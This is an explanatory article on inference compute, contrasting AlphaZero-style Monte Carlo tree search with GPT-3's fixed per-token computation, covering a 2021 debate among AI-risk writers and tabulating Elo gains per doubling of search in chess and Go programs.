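# Inference compute in AlphaZero-style game search and in language models, and what it means for the cost of AI

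## What is the difference between AlphaZero and GPT-3 that this question is about?

Inference compute is the computation that a trained AI system uses each time somebody runs it. AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go that DeepMind presented in 2017, plays better when it gets more computation for each move, so its owner can pay more to get stronger play from the same trained system. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, had no comparable setting. It used a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, so users could pay for more text but had no obvious way to pay for better text. Newer language models do have a setting for how much they write before answering, which developers call reasoning effort.

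The difference matters for the cost of AI. If every answer takes the same amount of compute, anyone can estimate how many answers a stock of chips will produce by dividing the chips' capacity by that amount. There is no single estimate for a system like AlphaZero, because the same chips can run many weak players or a few strong ones.

### Neural networks and the computation they use

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, which may encode a chess position or a stretch of text, passes them through a series of layers that mostly multiply and add, and outputs another list of numbers. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Engineers measure the work in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. In an ordinary network, every forward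 pass uses the same layers and parameters, so two inputs of equal length take the same number of FLOP even if one is much harder, as when AlphaZero's network evaluates a trivial checkmate and a deep endgame.

Training sets the network's parameters, which start out random. The training program runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developer pays for training compute once, then for inference compute every time the network is used.

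*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) puts GPT-3's training compute at several thousand petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so the total is a few times 10^23 FLOP. The paper estimates that generating 100 pages of text with the trained model takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity. It also lists among the model's limitations that networks of this size are expensive and inconvenient to run. Electricity is only part of the cost, because running GPT-3 also requires enough hardware to hold all its parameters.

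AlphaZero also used far more hardware for training than for play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that training used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate practice games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. The finished program played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs. Most of the training chips were running forward passes to play games, but that work still counts as training compute because it happened once and produced the network.

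### Elo ratings

Strength at a game needs a scale of its own, and the usual one is Elo, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Its core is a rule that turns a gap between two ratings into a prediction. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A gap of 100 points gives 0.64, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

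In its best-known match, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. With half a point for each draw, it scored 64 out of 100, which means it was about 100 Elo points stronger under the conditions of that match. Elo figures need some care, partly because a player who won 64 games and lost 36 would have the same rating gap. Silver and colleagues also note that the many draws in top-level chess compress the scale compared with shogi or Go. Ratings also depend on the pool of players and the time limits.

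### The two systems

AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and no examples of human play, and learns by playing against itself. It chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and calls a neural network repeatedly. Training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search will favour in a given position and how the game will end. The number of network calls per move is a setting. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess. In the match against Stockfish, it had a minute per move and searched about 80,000 positions a second, for a total of nearly five million positions, about 6,000 times as many. The network was the same size as in training and each forward pass involved the same arithmetic, so the extra computation came from running more passes.

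GPT-3 is a network that predicts the next token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. To write, it predicts a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. It has 175 billion parameters, and Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens. It drew attention because it could take on tasks nobody had specially trained it for. A user described the task in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continued the text with no change to its parameters.

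Larger networks performed better. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose. A user who wanted better answers than GPT-3 gave therefore had to wait for somebody to train a bigger model. This was partly a design choice. Brown and colleagues mention earlier work, such as "adaptive computation time", that increased a network's computation without adding parameters, but they decided to scale both together.

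From the start, GPT-3 could use somewhat more computation on an answer if it was given a longer prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt, and 71.2% with as many as the researchers chose to fit in. The extra examples also add information, so the gain is not due to computation alone. The room for more examples was also limited, because GPT-3 could process no more than 2,048 tokens at a time.

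### The exchange of 2021

The contrast between AlphaZero and GPT-3 entered the debate about AI through an argument over its dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In early September 2021 he answered questions from a group of mostly anonymous invitees in a chatroom, and the transcript was published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Yudkowsky pictured the world ending through an AGI that its operators can make more powerful by adding computing resources, after a long period in which it is safe at low settings and lethal at high ones. In one of his scenarios, a rival steals the code and, without training anything new, reruns it "with higher bounds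 on the for loops", which means the program repeats its steps more times.

One participant found this implausible for the systems of the day, writing that GPT would not kill everybody however much computing power it was given. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaZero and MuZero scale with more computing power, and that he thought AlphaFold 2 did too. (MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns how a game works and does not need the rules to plan; AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins.) He wrote that GPT-3 "doesn't scale", and that for this reason he expected an AGI to be more like MuZero, mainly in having some way to scale.

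The statement about GPT-3 makes sense if "scale" refers to inference compute. It then means that using more compute to run GPT-3 after training does not make it cleverer. If "scale" refers to training compute, the statement is false, as the curves of Brown and colleagues show. Yudkowsky is very unlikely to have meant that, because earlier in the same conversation he called it an unpleasant surprise how fast systems that generalise improve with more compute. On the inference reading, the claims about GPT-3 and AlphaZero are both empirical, and Silver and colleagues had already published measurements of AlphaZero's playing strength against thinking time. The expectation about AGI is a forecast. It rests on the further premise that a general intelligence will be able to turn more computation into better results, which no experiment on GPT-3 or AlphaZero tests.

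Yudkowsky came closer to giving a reason for the premise a few weeks later, in a conversation that MIRI dates to 4 October. He and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, were discussing whether humans' rapid rise is a guide to how fast AI will advance. Ngo had once found the analogy fairly compelling, but he now thought the human case owed much to a sudden cultural shift that AI training would not repeat. Yudkowsky answered that AI would have advantages of its own, because human brains do not "scale and mesh", whereas one could plausibly just run more and more of an AI.

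Ngo said that this argument, too, had lost force for him on closer study, because with the methods of the day it was "pretty difficult" to make a neural network use more computation at run time. He still thought that differences between humans and AIs in how well they can use extra computation were clearly important. His claim was an empirical one about the techniques of 2021, and it needs a qualification he did not state. AlphaZero contains a neural network and had been using extra computation at run time for years. The network itself is as fixed as any other, but the search procedure around it can use more computation. Ngo's remark applies to networks without such a procedure, which in 2021 included language models as people ordinarily used them.

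Yudkowsky did not contest the factual point but disputed its importance. He replied that architectures that have trouble using more compute are liable to need better versions for that reason, and that somebody would plausibly invent those before general intelligence became practical. His prediction about future research would be wrong if general AI arrived in a form that could not use extra computation at run time. He still looked to the AlphaZero line of work for the way forward. In a discussion with Christiano on 3 November, he placed EfficientZero, a successor of MuZero, at the frontier of "the most AGI-ish part" of modern AI.

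Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected to the claim about GPT-3 itself. Gwern's essay on the *scaling hypothesis* had described how making GPT-3 much larger kept bringing benefits where many people expected diminishing returns. Responding online to Yudkowsky's remark, Gwern took it to be about run-time computation and agreed with half of it. AlphaZero and MuZero can use almost any amount of computation to plan further ahead and play better. AlphaFold seemed a weaker example. It can refine its output over many iterations, but Gwern had not heard that this helped much. Gwern also granted that there was no obvious way to improve GPT-3 by planning, as search improves MuZero.

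Gwern disagreed that GPT-3's power was fixed once training ended, because people kept finding ways to get more out of it. With best-of sampling, a user has the model write several answers and keeps the best, which according to Gwern immediately and greatly improved quality or correctness. A user can also chain prompts, using the output of one as the input of the next. With Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs, a user can generate many candidates and use a compiler or interpreter to find which ones work. A dialogue that leads the model through a problem step by step, which Gwern called an inner monologue, produced large gains on mathematical word problems. Gwern judged many of these gains to be so large that a model would have to be several orders of magnitude bigger to match them in a single forward pass.

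Gwern's examples of best-of sampling, chained prompts and step-by-step dialogue bear directly on Yudkowsky's claim because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. Gwern also cited summaries of entire books and improvements in translation, but these are weaker evidence because they mix inference compute with training compute. The book summaries needed some further training of the model, and the translation gains came from training it on its own output.

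Gwern also cautioned more generally against claiming that a language model lacks an ability, because "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge, but not the absence". Even a hundred bad answers may only show that the prompts were bad. On this view, the difficulty of making GPT-3 plan could come from the oddity of using ordinary language to steer a model that nobody had trained to plan. Gwern concluded that people should expect larger models to have even more capacity for planning at run time, which is again a forecast.

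Gwern thought that run-time computation could replace model size only up to a point. Training costs more than search, but the returns to search diminish faster, so eventually a developer does better to train a stronger network. Gwern supposed that the same held for language models, and that on some tasks, running a version of GPT-3 with about one billion parameters hundreds or thousands of times would not match running the full model once or a few times.

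Measurement can settle the dispute over GPT-3. Plotting a trained model's score at a range of inference budgets, with its parameters held constant, gives a performance-cost curve. Such a curve had existed for AlphaZero since 2017, with thinking time as a proxy for cost. Gwern's examples for GPT-3 were separate gains from separate techniques, and they didn't establish how far any of those gains would keep increasing with a larger budget.

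## How does a game program turn extra computation into better moves?

AlphaZero uses extra computation to find better moves through Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations and runs the network on a new position each time it extends the tree. DeepMind had already used nearly the same method in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from earlier in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes that method in full.

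### The network's two outputs

Given a position, the network computes a list of move probabilities, p, and a value, v. The probabilities show which moves look worth considering. In Go the list has 362 entries, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. In chess, AlphaZero's list has 4,672 entries, most of them illegal in any given position. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The value v estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

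A program uses the least computation when it plays from p alone, running the network once per move and making the move with the highest probability. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered such a player in a tournament, and the same network was far stronger with search.

### One simulation

Each node in the search tree is a position, and each branch is a move. For every move a from a position s, the program stores three numbers. P(s,a) is the probability the network assigns to the move, also called its prior. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, and Q(s,a) is the average result of those simulations.

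A simulation begins with selection. It starts at the current position, called the root, and at each position on the way down it follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

"Total visits" means the visits so far to all the moves from s. The first term, Q, favors moves that have done well. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for exploring. P makes the bonus larger for moves that the network rates highly, and dividing by 1 + N(s,a) shrinks it as a move collects visits. The square root makes a move's bonus grow while the search visits other moves, so the search eventually tries every move with P above zero. The constant c sets how much exploration counts against results. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a recent chess system, built on AlphaZero's method, that sets c to 1.5.

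A short search depends mostly on the network's initial estimates, but accumulated results outweigh them as the search continues, because the bonus term shrinks. If a move keeps receiving a fixed share x of the visits, its bonus after n total visits is roughly c·P / (x·√n), so a hundred times as many visits make it ten times smaller.

Selection ends when the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds this position (expansion) and runs the network on it once (evaluation). The probabilities p become the priors of the new position's moves, and v becomes the result of the simulation. If the game is over at that point, the program uses the actual result instead of running the network. Earlier Go programs evaluated a position by playing quick, partly random games from it to the end, which is where the name "Monte Carlo" comes from. AlphaGo Zero dropped these games.

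The last step is backup. The program carries the result back up the path to the root, adding one visit to each move along the way and updating that move's average. It reverses the result's sign at every level, because a good result for one player is bad for the other.

When the search budget runs out, the program plays the most-visited move from the root. Visit counts are a safer guide than average evaluations, since a move with a single lucky evaluation can have a high average. The program then keeps the part of the tree below the move it played and discards the rest, so it can reuse some of the work on the next turn.

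### A worked example

Suppose White has three legal moves in a chess position: a rook can capture a pawn, a pawn can advance to give the king an escape square, or the king can step into the corner. The network gives these moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The capture is a blunder because the rook stops guarding White's back rank, where Black can then give checkmate. After the capture, the network gives Black's mating move a probability of 0.3 and an ordinary defensive reply 0.7.

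These numbers are invented. The example uses c = 1.5 and sets Q to 0 for unvisited moves. On the first simulation the total visit count is zero, which would make every score zero, so the example uses a total of 1 instead, as Braun's system does. Results are from White's side.

| Simulation | Score: capture | Score: escape square | Score: corner | Move followed | Result | Visits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
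| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | capture | +0.4 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.15 | capture | +0.3 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.21 | capture | −1 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.26 | escape square | +0.3 | 3, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.30 | escape square | +0.4 | 3, 2, 0 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 | escape square | +0.2 | 3, 3, 0 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.37 | escape square | +0.3 | 3, 4, 0 |
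| 8 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.40 | escape square | +0.3 | 3, 5, 0 |

The first simulation follows the capture because of its high prior. With White a pawn ahead, the network returns +0.4. The second simulation follows the capture again, then Black's defensive reply, the one of the two replies with the higher prior, and the network returns +0.3.

On the third simulation, the program scores Black's replies from Black's side. The defensive reply now has an average of −0.3 and a bonus of 1.5 × 0.7 × 1 / 2 = 0.525, for a total of 0.225. The mating move has no visits, so its score is just its bonus, 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The search follows the mating move and finds checkmate. Under the rules, this is a loss for White, scored as −1, so the capture's average falls from +0.35 to −0.1.

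From then on, the escape square has the best score. A program that stopped after five simulations would still play the capture and could lose on the next move. After six the two moves are level, and after seven or eight the program plays the escape square. A ninth simulation would return to the capture, whose bonus has been growing. It would choose the mating reply again, because that reply now averages +1 for Black, and the capture's average would fall to −0.325. As visits add up, a move's average gives more and more weight to the opponent's best reply.

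A refutation takes more computation to find when the network gives it a low prior probability. In this example, if the network had given the mating reply a probability of 0.01, and the defensive reply had kept returning +0.3, the search would have found the mate on the eighteenth visit to the capture instead of the third.

In practice, the preferred move can keep changing well beyond eight simulations. Braun compared 600-visit and 10,000-visit searches by the same network and found that they chose the same best move in only 72.4% of positions.

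### Why more simulations help

The search relies on an exact model of the game. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the complete rules, which the program uses to work out which position follows each move, when a game has ended and who has won. Even a sequence of twenty moves in the search could therefore occur in a real game. If the program had to guess the effect of each move, its errors could build up over the sequence.

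The result of a finished game is certain. In the example, the network misjudged the capture, and the search corrected the error by applying the rules. Deeper searches more often reach positions that are finished or much easier to judge than the position at the root.

Averaging corrects some of the errors in the remaining evaluations. If n evaluations have independent errors of typical size σ, their average has an error of about σ/√n. But the errors of a single network aren't independent, because a network that misjudges one position will often misjudge similar ones. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ at 0.2, even an unlimited number of evaluations leaves a fifth of the original variance. Oren, de Vries and colleagues note in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) that search methods in general face this problem and work extremely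 well despite it.

The program can calculate exactly how a move changes the board, but it also has to predict the opponent's moves, and it assumes that the opponent would choose as it does. This assumption can make extra search harmful. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of AlphaZero's type, in games where it started without its queen. A player that far behind needs the opponent to make mistakes. Against a fixed opponent, the program won 23% of games with 100 positions searched per move and 35% with 800, but only 25% with 20,000. Joshi then changed the search so that it stopped improving the opponent's replies after a small number of visits to a position. With this model of a fallible opponent, the program won 82% of games at 20,000 positions. The standard assumption is much more accurate in ordinary chess between strong players.

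### Search as policy improvement

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. The network's output p is one policy, and dividing the search's visit counts by their total gives another. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues observe that the search's policy usually selects much stronger moves than p does, so they call the search a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes in a policy and returns a better one.

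*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) formally defines policy improvement. The new policy's expected result must be at least as good as the old one's from every position and strictly better from at least one, unless the old policy was already optimal. The paper names Monte Carlo tree search as a prominent example, but AlphaZero's version does not always meet the definition. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) points out that AlphaZero's search does not guarantee improvement with few simulations. In the worked example, five simulations only returned the network's own mistaken choice.

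A later variant called Gumbel AlphaZero addresses this weakness. At the root, it draws a limited set of candidate moves, divides the simulations among them, drops the weaker candidates and repeats until one is left. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers can prove that this kind of search improves the policy, which is unusual among variants of the method. But Oren, de Vries and colleagues caution that a policy that is better according to approximate values may not be better in the actual game.

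AlphaGo Zero used the improvement to train its network. The program played games against itself and searched before every move. For each position, it stored the search's probabilities π and the final result z of the game, as seen by the player to move. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a) + k·‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the predicted value is close to the real result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The third term, weighted by k, is a minor penalty on large parameters that discourages the network from memorising its training data.

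In the worked example, the visit counts 3, 5 and 0 give π = (0.375, 0.625, 0), while the network had p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The second term is 0.94 and would fall to 0.66 if p matched π. Training on this position therefore raises the probability of the escape square and lowers that of the capture. When a similar position comes up, the search starts from a better first guess and can use its simulations to make finer distinctions between moves.

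The loop then repeats, as the better network makes the search stronger, which in turn produces better training targets. In its three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, using 1,600 simulations for each move. After training, a single forward pass of the network could produce some of what the search had needed many passes to find.

### Alpha-beta search

Stockfish, AlphaZero's opponent in the 2017 match, instead uses alpha-beta search, which the strongest chess programs had relied on for at least four decades. It builds on a principle called minimax. *Minibal* (2026) describes the basic version, which builds the tree to a fixed depth, evaluates the positions at the bottom and passes the values up, assuming both sides play their best. A position takes the highest value among its successors when it is the program's turn, and the lowest when it is the opponent's.

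In the worked example, the capture led to +0.3 after one reply and −1 after the other, so its minimax value is −1. A two-move minimax search would have rejected the capture whatever probabilities a network had given the replies, because minimax tries every move. Monte Carlo tree search deliberately leaves moves out. The traditional argument for trying every move is that a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack, and Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that generations of programmers learned to do so for this reason.

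Trying everything is impractical because the tree is so large. With about 35 legal moves in each position, a search eight moves deep has 35^8, or over two trillion, positions at the bottom. Alpha-beta pruning skips the parts of the tree that cannot affect the answer. Suppose the program has already found that the escape square is worth at least +0.2. When it then finds the mating reply to the capture, it can ignore Black's other replies, because the capture is already worse than the escape. If the program always looked at the best moves first, it would need to examine only about 2 × 35^4, or three million, of the positions at the bottom. Pruning saves much less when the moves are poorly ordered.

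Good ordering matters so much that Stockfish uses the results of a shallower search to order the moves for a deeper one. The 2017 version also cut branches by rules of thumb that are usually but not always right, such as dismissing a line if the player would still be doing too well after skipping a turn. It evaluated positions with a human-designed formula that added up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The formula was reliable only in quiet positions, so the program first played out any pending captures.

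Stockfish scores a position with a weighted sum of its features, which is quick to compute. Silver and colleagues report that it searched 70 million positions a second, 875 times as many as AlphaZero's 80,000. The gap shows that AlphaZero was much more selective about which positions to examine. It is a poor guide to the two programs' relative costs, because a network evaluation takes far more arithmetic than a weighted sum and the programs ran on different hardware.

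Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging also works better than minimax with a neural network. A network can make large errors on individual positions. Averaging tends to cancel them, whereas minimax passes the largest ones up the tree. Suppose a hundred positions are equally good and each evaluation has an independent, normally distributed error of typical size σ. The average of the hundred evaluations is off by about 0.1σ, but the highest is too high by about 2.5σ.

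This explanation is plausible, but Silver and colleagues did not test it separately from the rest of the system. Averaging can't be the whole reason for AlphaZero's success, since they note that earlier chess programs using Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than those using alpha-beta. A neural network can also be used without averaging, as in Stockfish, which since 2020 has evaluated positions with a small, fast network inside an alpha-beta search.

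### The range of the cost setting

In the chess match, AlphaZero examined about 4.8 million positions for each move. The same trained network can also play without search, using one evaluation per move and so about 4.8 million times less computation.

The figure is approximate, because positions where the game is over need no forward pass and the program reuses part of its search tree from the previous move. It also varies with the game. AlphaZero searched 40,000 positions a second in shogi and 16,000 in Go, or 2.4 million and just under one million a minute. The upper end reflects the match's time limit, and allowing two minutes a move would double it if the machine had enough memory for the tree.

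A machine that evaluates 80,000 chess positions a second could in principle make 80,000 moves a second using the network alone, without search. It could make 100 moves a second with the 800 simulations per move that AlphaZero used in training, and it makes one move a minute at the match setting.

A much smaller project shows a similar range. Braun trained a chess network with 6.32 million parameters in two and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs (the chips most commonly used for neural networks). The finished network played better with each increase from no search to 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 searches per move. Braun estimates that the largest setting takes less than five seconds a move.

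### Running the search in parallel

More chips can shorten the wait for a move, but the search is sequential because each simulation uses the results of earlier ones to choose its path. If three workers started the worked example at the same moment, all three would follow the capture and evaluate the same position. The network would return the same number each time, so the second and third evaluations would add no information.

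The usual way to keep parallel workers from searching the same moves is virtual loss. As *Watch the Unobserved* (2018) explains, each worker lowers the value of the moves on its path as it selects them, then restores the value when its result comes in. In the meantime, other workers tend to choose different moves. AlphaGo Zero used this method and evaluated positions in batches of eight.

Virtual loss spreads the workers out, but it also changes the search. Suppose each unfinished simulation in the worked example counts as a visit with a result of −1. The first worker then follows the capture, the second the escape square and the third the king move. After three simulations, the parallel search has tried each move once and none of Black's replies, whereas the sequential search had already found the checkmate.

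Liu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, analysed the trade-off in running simulations in parallel. When evaluations take up most of the time, M workers make the search almost M times as fast, but some simulations go to moves that a fully informed search would have avoided. For a tree two levels deep, and a method that keeps track of unfinished simulations, they proved that the extra loss is at most of the order of M/√(ln n) after n simulations. This bound shrinks slowly towards zero as the search gets longer. Going from a thousand simulations to a million lowers it by only 29%.

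Braun measured the effect of evaluating several positions at a time in chess, using matches against a fixed version of Stockfish. With 1,000 searches per move, evaluating four at a time made the matches about five times as fast and lowered the program's rating by 19 Elo points. Evaluating sixteen at a time made them about eleven times as fast and lowered it by 45 points. Both losses are smaller than the uncertainty of the matches. But with only 100 searches per move, evaluating sixteen at a time lowered the rating by about 235 points. Choosing positions too early does less harm in a long search, which would have visited many of them eventually.

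Giving each worker its own tree doesn't solve the problem because, as Oren, de Vries and colleagues explain, trees built with the same network and selection rule come out nearly alike. Virtual loss has a practical drawback too, because workers at the same position have to take turns to see each other's adjustments. The researchers' method replaces the fixed selection rule with a random draw that favours good moves, so many workers can choose paths independently. It also counts duplicate evaluations only once. With the same numbers of search rounds and workers, it matched or beat versions with virtual loss across tests that included chess and Go.

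These losses don't arise when a machine plays many separate games at once. During training, each self-play process in Braun's system advanced 512 games together and filled the GPU's batches with positions from different trees. The search in each tree could then wait for its results while the GPU worked on the others. When a player is waiting for a single move, there is only one tree to search, so speeding up that move requires either faster chips or a less well-informed search.

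## How much strength does more search buy, and where does it stop?

DeepMind rated the final AlphaGo Zero network both with and without search, in a tournament that gave every program 5 seconds a move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues had trained this network for about 40 days on 29 million games, and it was twice as deep as the one in their three-day run.

| Program | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|
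| AlphaGo Zero with search | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | one forward pass per move | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to the same network's rating. Without search, the network rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 GPUs.

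Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, so about 20,000 would fit into 5 seconds. Going from one evaluation to 20,000 takes 14.3 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 150 Elo on average. This estimate is not very sensitive to the number of simulations. It would be 160 Elo if the deeper network managed only 10,000, and 131 Elo with 80,000, which AlphaZero's later speed in Go would allow.

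These ratings probably exaggerate the gap. A 2,130-point difference implies that the bare network would score about one point in 200,000 games. No tournament can test that directly, so the figure depends on a chain of results against players of intermediate strength, most of them relatives of AlphaGo Zero. A program with more search finds nearly everything its weaker relative finds, and more, so it exploits that relative's mistakes more reliably than an unrelated program's. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call this "self-play bias". They included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high, but those matches tie only the lower part of the scale to human results.

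### AlphaZero's thinking time

The tournament gives only the two ends of AlphaGo Zero's curve of playing strength against search compute, but Silver and colleagues measured points in between for AlphaZero. They varied the thinking time per move in chess and shogi and plotted AlphaZero's rating beside that of a leading alpha-beta program, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi. In each game, they set zero on the rating scale to the alpha-beta program's strength with 40 milliseconds a move. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than either opponent, and they concluded that this called into question the common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently superior in these games.

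However, the programs were at very different points on their curves of strength against search. At the speeds reported for the match, AlphaZero could examine about 3,200 chess positions in 40 milliseconds and Stockfish about 2.8 million. If gains shrink as a search grows, the program with the smaller search should gain more from the next doubling, regardless of its search method.

Stockfish may also have been short of memory. It stores positions it has already searched in a table, which was one gigabyte in the match. It examined about 4.2 billion positions in a minute, so the table had room for about two bits for each. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), a copy of test data from the Stockfish project, suggests keeping this table less than 30% full to maintain strength. If the thinking-time experiment used the same setting, the limit would have hurt Stockfish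 most at the longest times and flattened its curve.

Later tests support part of the claim. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* covers more than 110,000 games played soon after the release of Stockfish 13. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) gained more than Stockfish as the number of positions per move grew, but above about 10,000 positions its gains shrank sharply and its strength nearly levelled off. The tester's hardware could not take Lc0 past 100,000 positions per move, far below the 4.8 million that AlphaZero searched in its match.

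*Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026) compared alpha-beta search and Monte Carlo tree search using the same small chess network, so both evaluated positions the same way. Fixed-depth alpha-beta levelled off at a rating of about 2,550, while Monte Carlo tree search reached 2,749 with 800 simulations. This fits Silver and colleagues' explanation that Monte Carlo tree search is less affected by a network's errors because it averages evaluations. But the alpha-beta program was basic. It searched every line to much the same depth and lacked most of Stockfish's refinements. The ratings were also uncertain by about 100 points.

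Competitions have not shown which method is better. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, from a list that tests engines at 40 moves in 15 minutes. But *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, with a new type of network, beat Stockfish in the final of a computer chess cup and won two other events. These results compare whole programs, including their networks and hardware, so they are weak evidence about search alone.

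### Gains per doubling

Braun published the most detailed recent curve of playing strength against search for a single AlphaZero-style network. The network played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, using 50 openings per match and playing each opening once as White and once as Black. Stockfish searched a fixed number of positions per move. The network's rating was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 searches added 798 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137.

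The steep part of this curve is less certain than the top. At each setting Braun tested two strengths of Stockfish and used the result closer to an even score. The two estimates differed by 4 points at 100,000 searches but by 128 points at 100 searches (2,328 and 2,456). The two largest searches also evaluated several positions at once, which weakens play a little, so their results slightly understate the gain from a fully sequential search.

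Alsakka's network gained 233 points between 800 and 12,800 simulations, or 58 per doubling, with no sign of slowing. Given the uncertainty at 800 and 12,800 simulations, the true gain per doubling could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 90 points. The gain from the first 800 simulations is less certain, because it was 286 points against one set of opponents but about 600 against an earlier set.

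In Go the gains are much larger. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) gives ratings for KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, at different numbers of visits, which are roughly simulations per move. One KataGo network is rated 2,738 with one visit and about 5,124 with 4,096 visits, an average gain of 199 points per doubling. A weaker network of a different design still gained 111 points when its visits doubled from 32,768 to 65,536. These ratings come from games among KataGo networks, so they may have the same upward bias as AlphaGo Zero's.

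Other tests double the time instead of the number of positions. The Stockfish project's older data include eightfold increases in time, one starting from ten-second games and another from one-minute games. *Doubling of time control*, a forum discussion, reports results for eight successive doublings with the engine Komodo 9.3 on one processor core, with 3,000 games. *time odds matches* compares newer engines with thinking times from one to sixteen seconds.

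| Program | Range of search or time | Elo per doubling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo (Go) | 1 to 4,096 visits | 199 | *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* |
| Small chess network | none to 100 searches | 120 | Braun |
| Same network | 100 to 1,000 | 141 | Braun |
| Same network | 1,000 to 10,000 | 57 | Braun |
| Same network | 10,000 to 100,000 | 41 | Braun |
| Another small chess network | 800 to 12,800 simulations | 58 | Alsakka |
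| Stockfish, older version | 10 to 80 seconds a game | about 131 | *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* |
| Stockfish, older version | 60 to 480 seconds a game | 73 | *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* |
| Komodo 9.3 | first doubling, from about 10 seconds | 144 | *Doubling of time control* |
| Komodo 9.3 | eighth doubling | 51 | *Doubling of time control* |
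| Stockfish 14 | 1 to 2 seconds | 37 | *time odds matches* |
| Stockfish 14 | 8 to 16 seconds | 27 | *time odds matches* |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 1 to 2 seconds | 55 | *time odds matches* |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 8 to 16 seconds | 34 | *time odds matches* |

The table mixes different opponents, openings and hardware, so comparisons within one test are safer than comparisons between tests. In most tests, the gain per doubling falls as the budget grows. Komodo 9.3 shows this most clearly, gaining 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points from successive doublings. Braun's network gained slightly more per doubling between 100 and 1,000 searches than it did below 100, but its rating at 100 is uncertain, so the increase may not be real.

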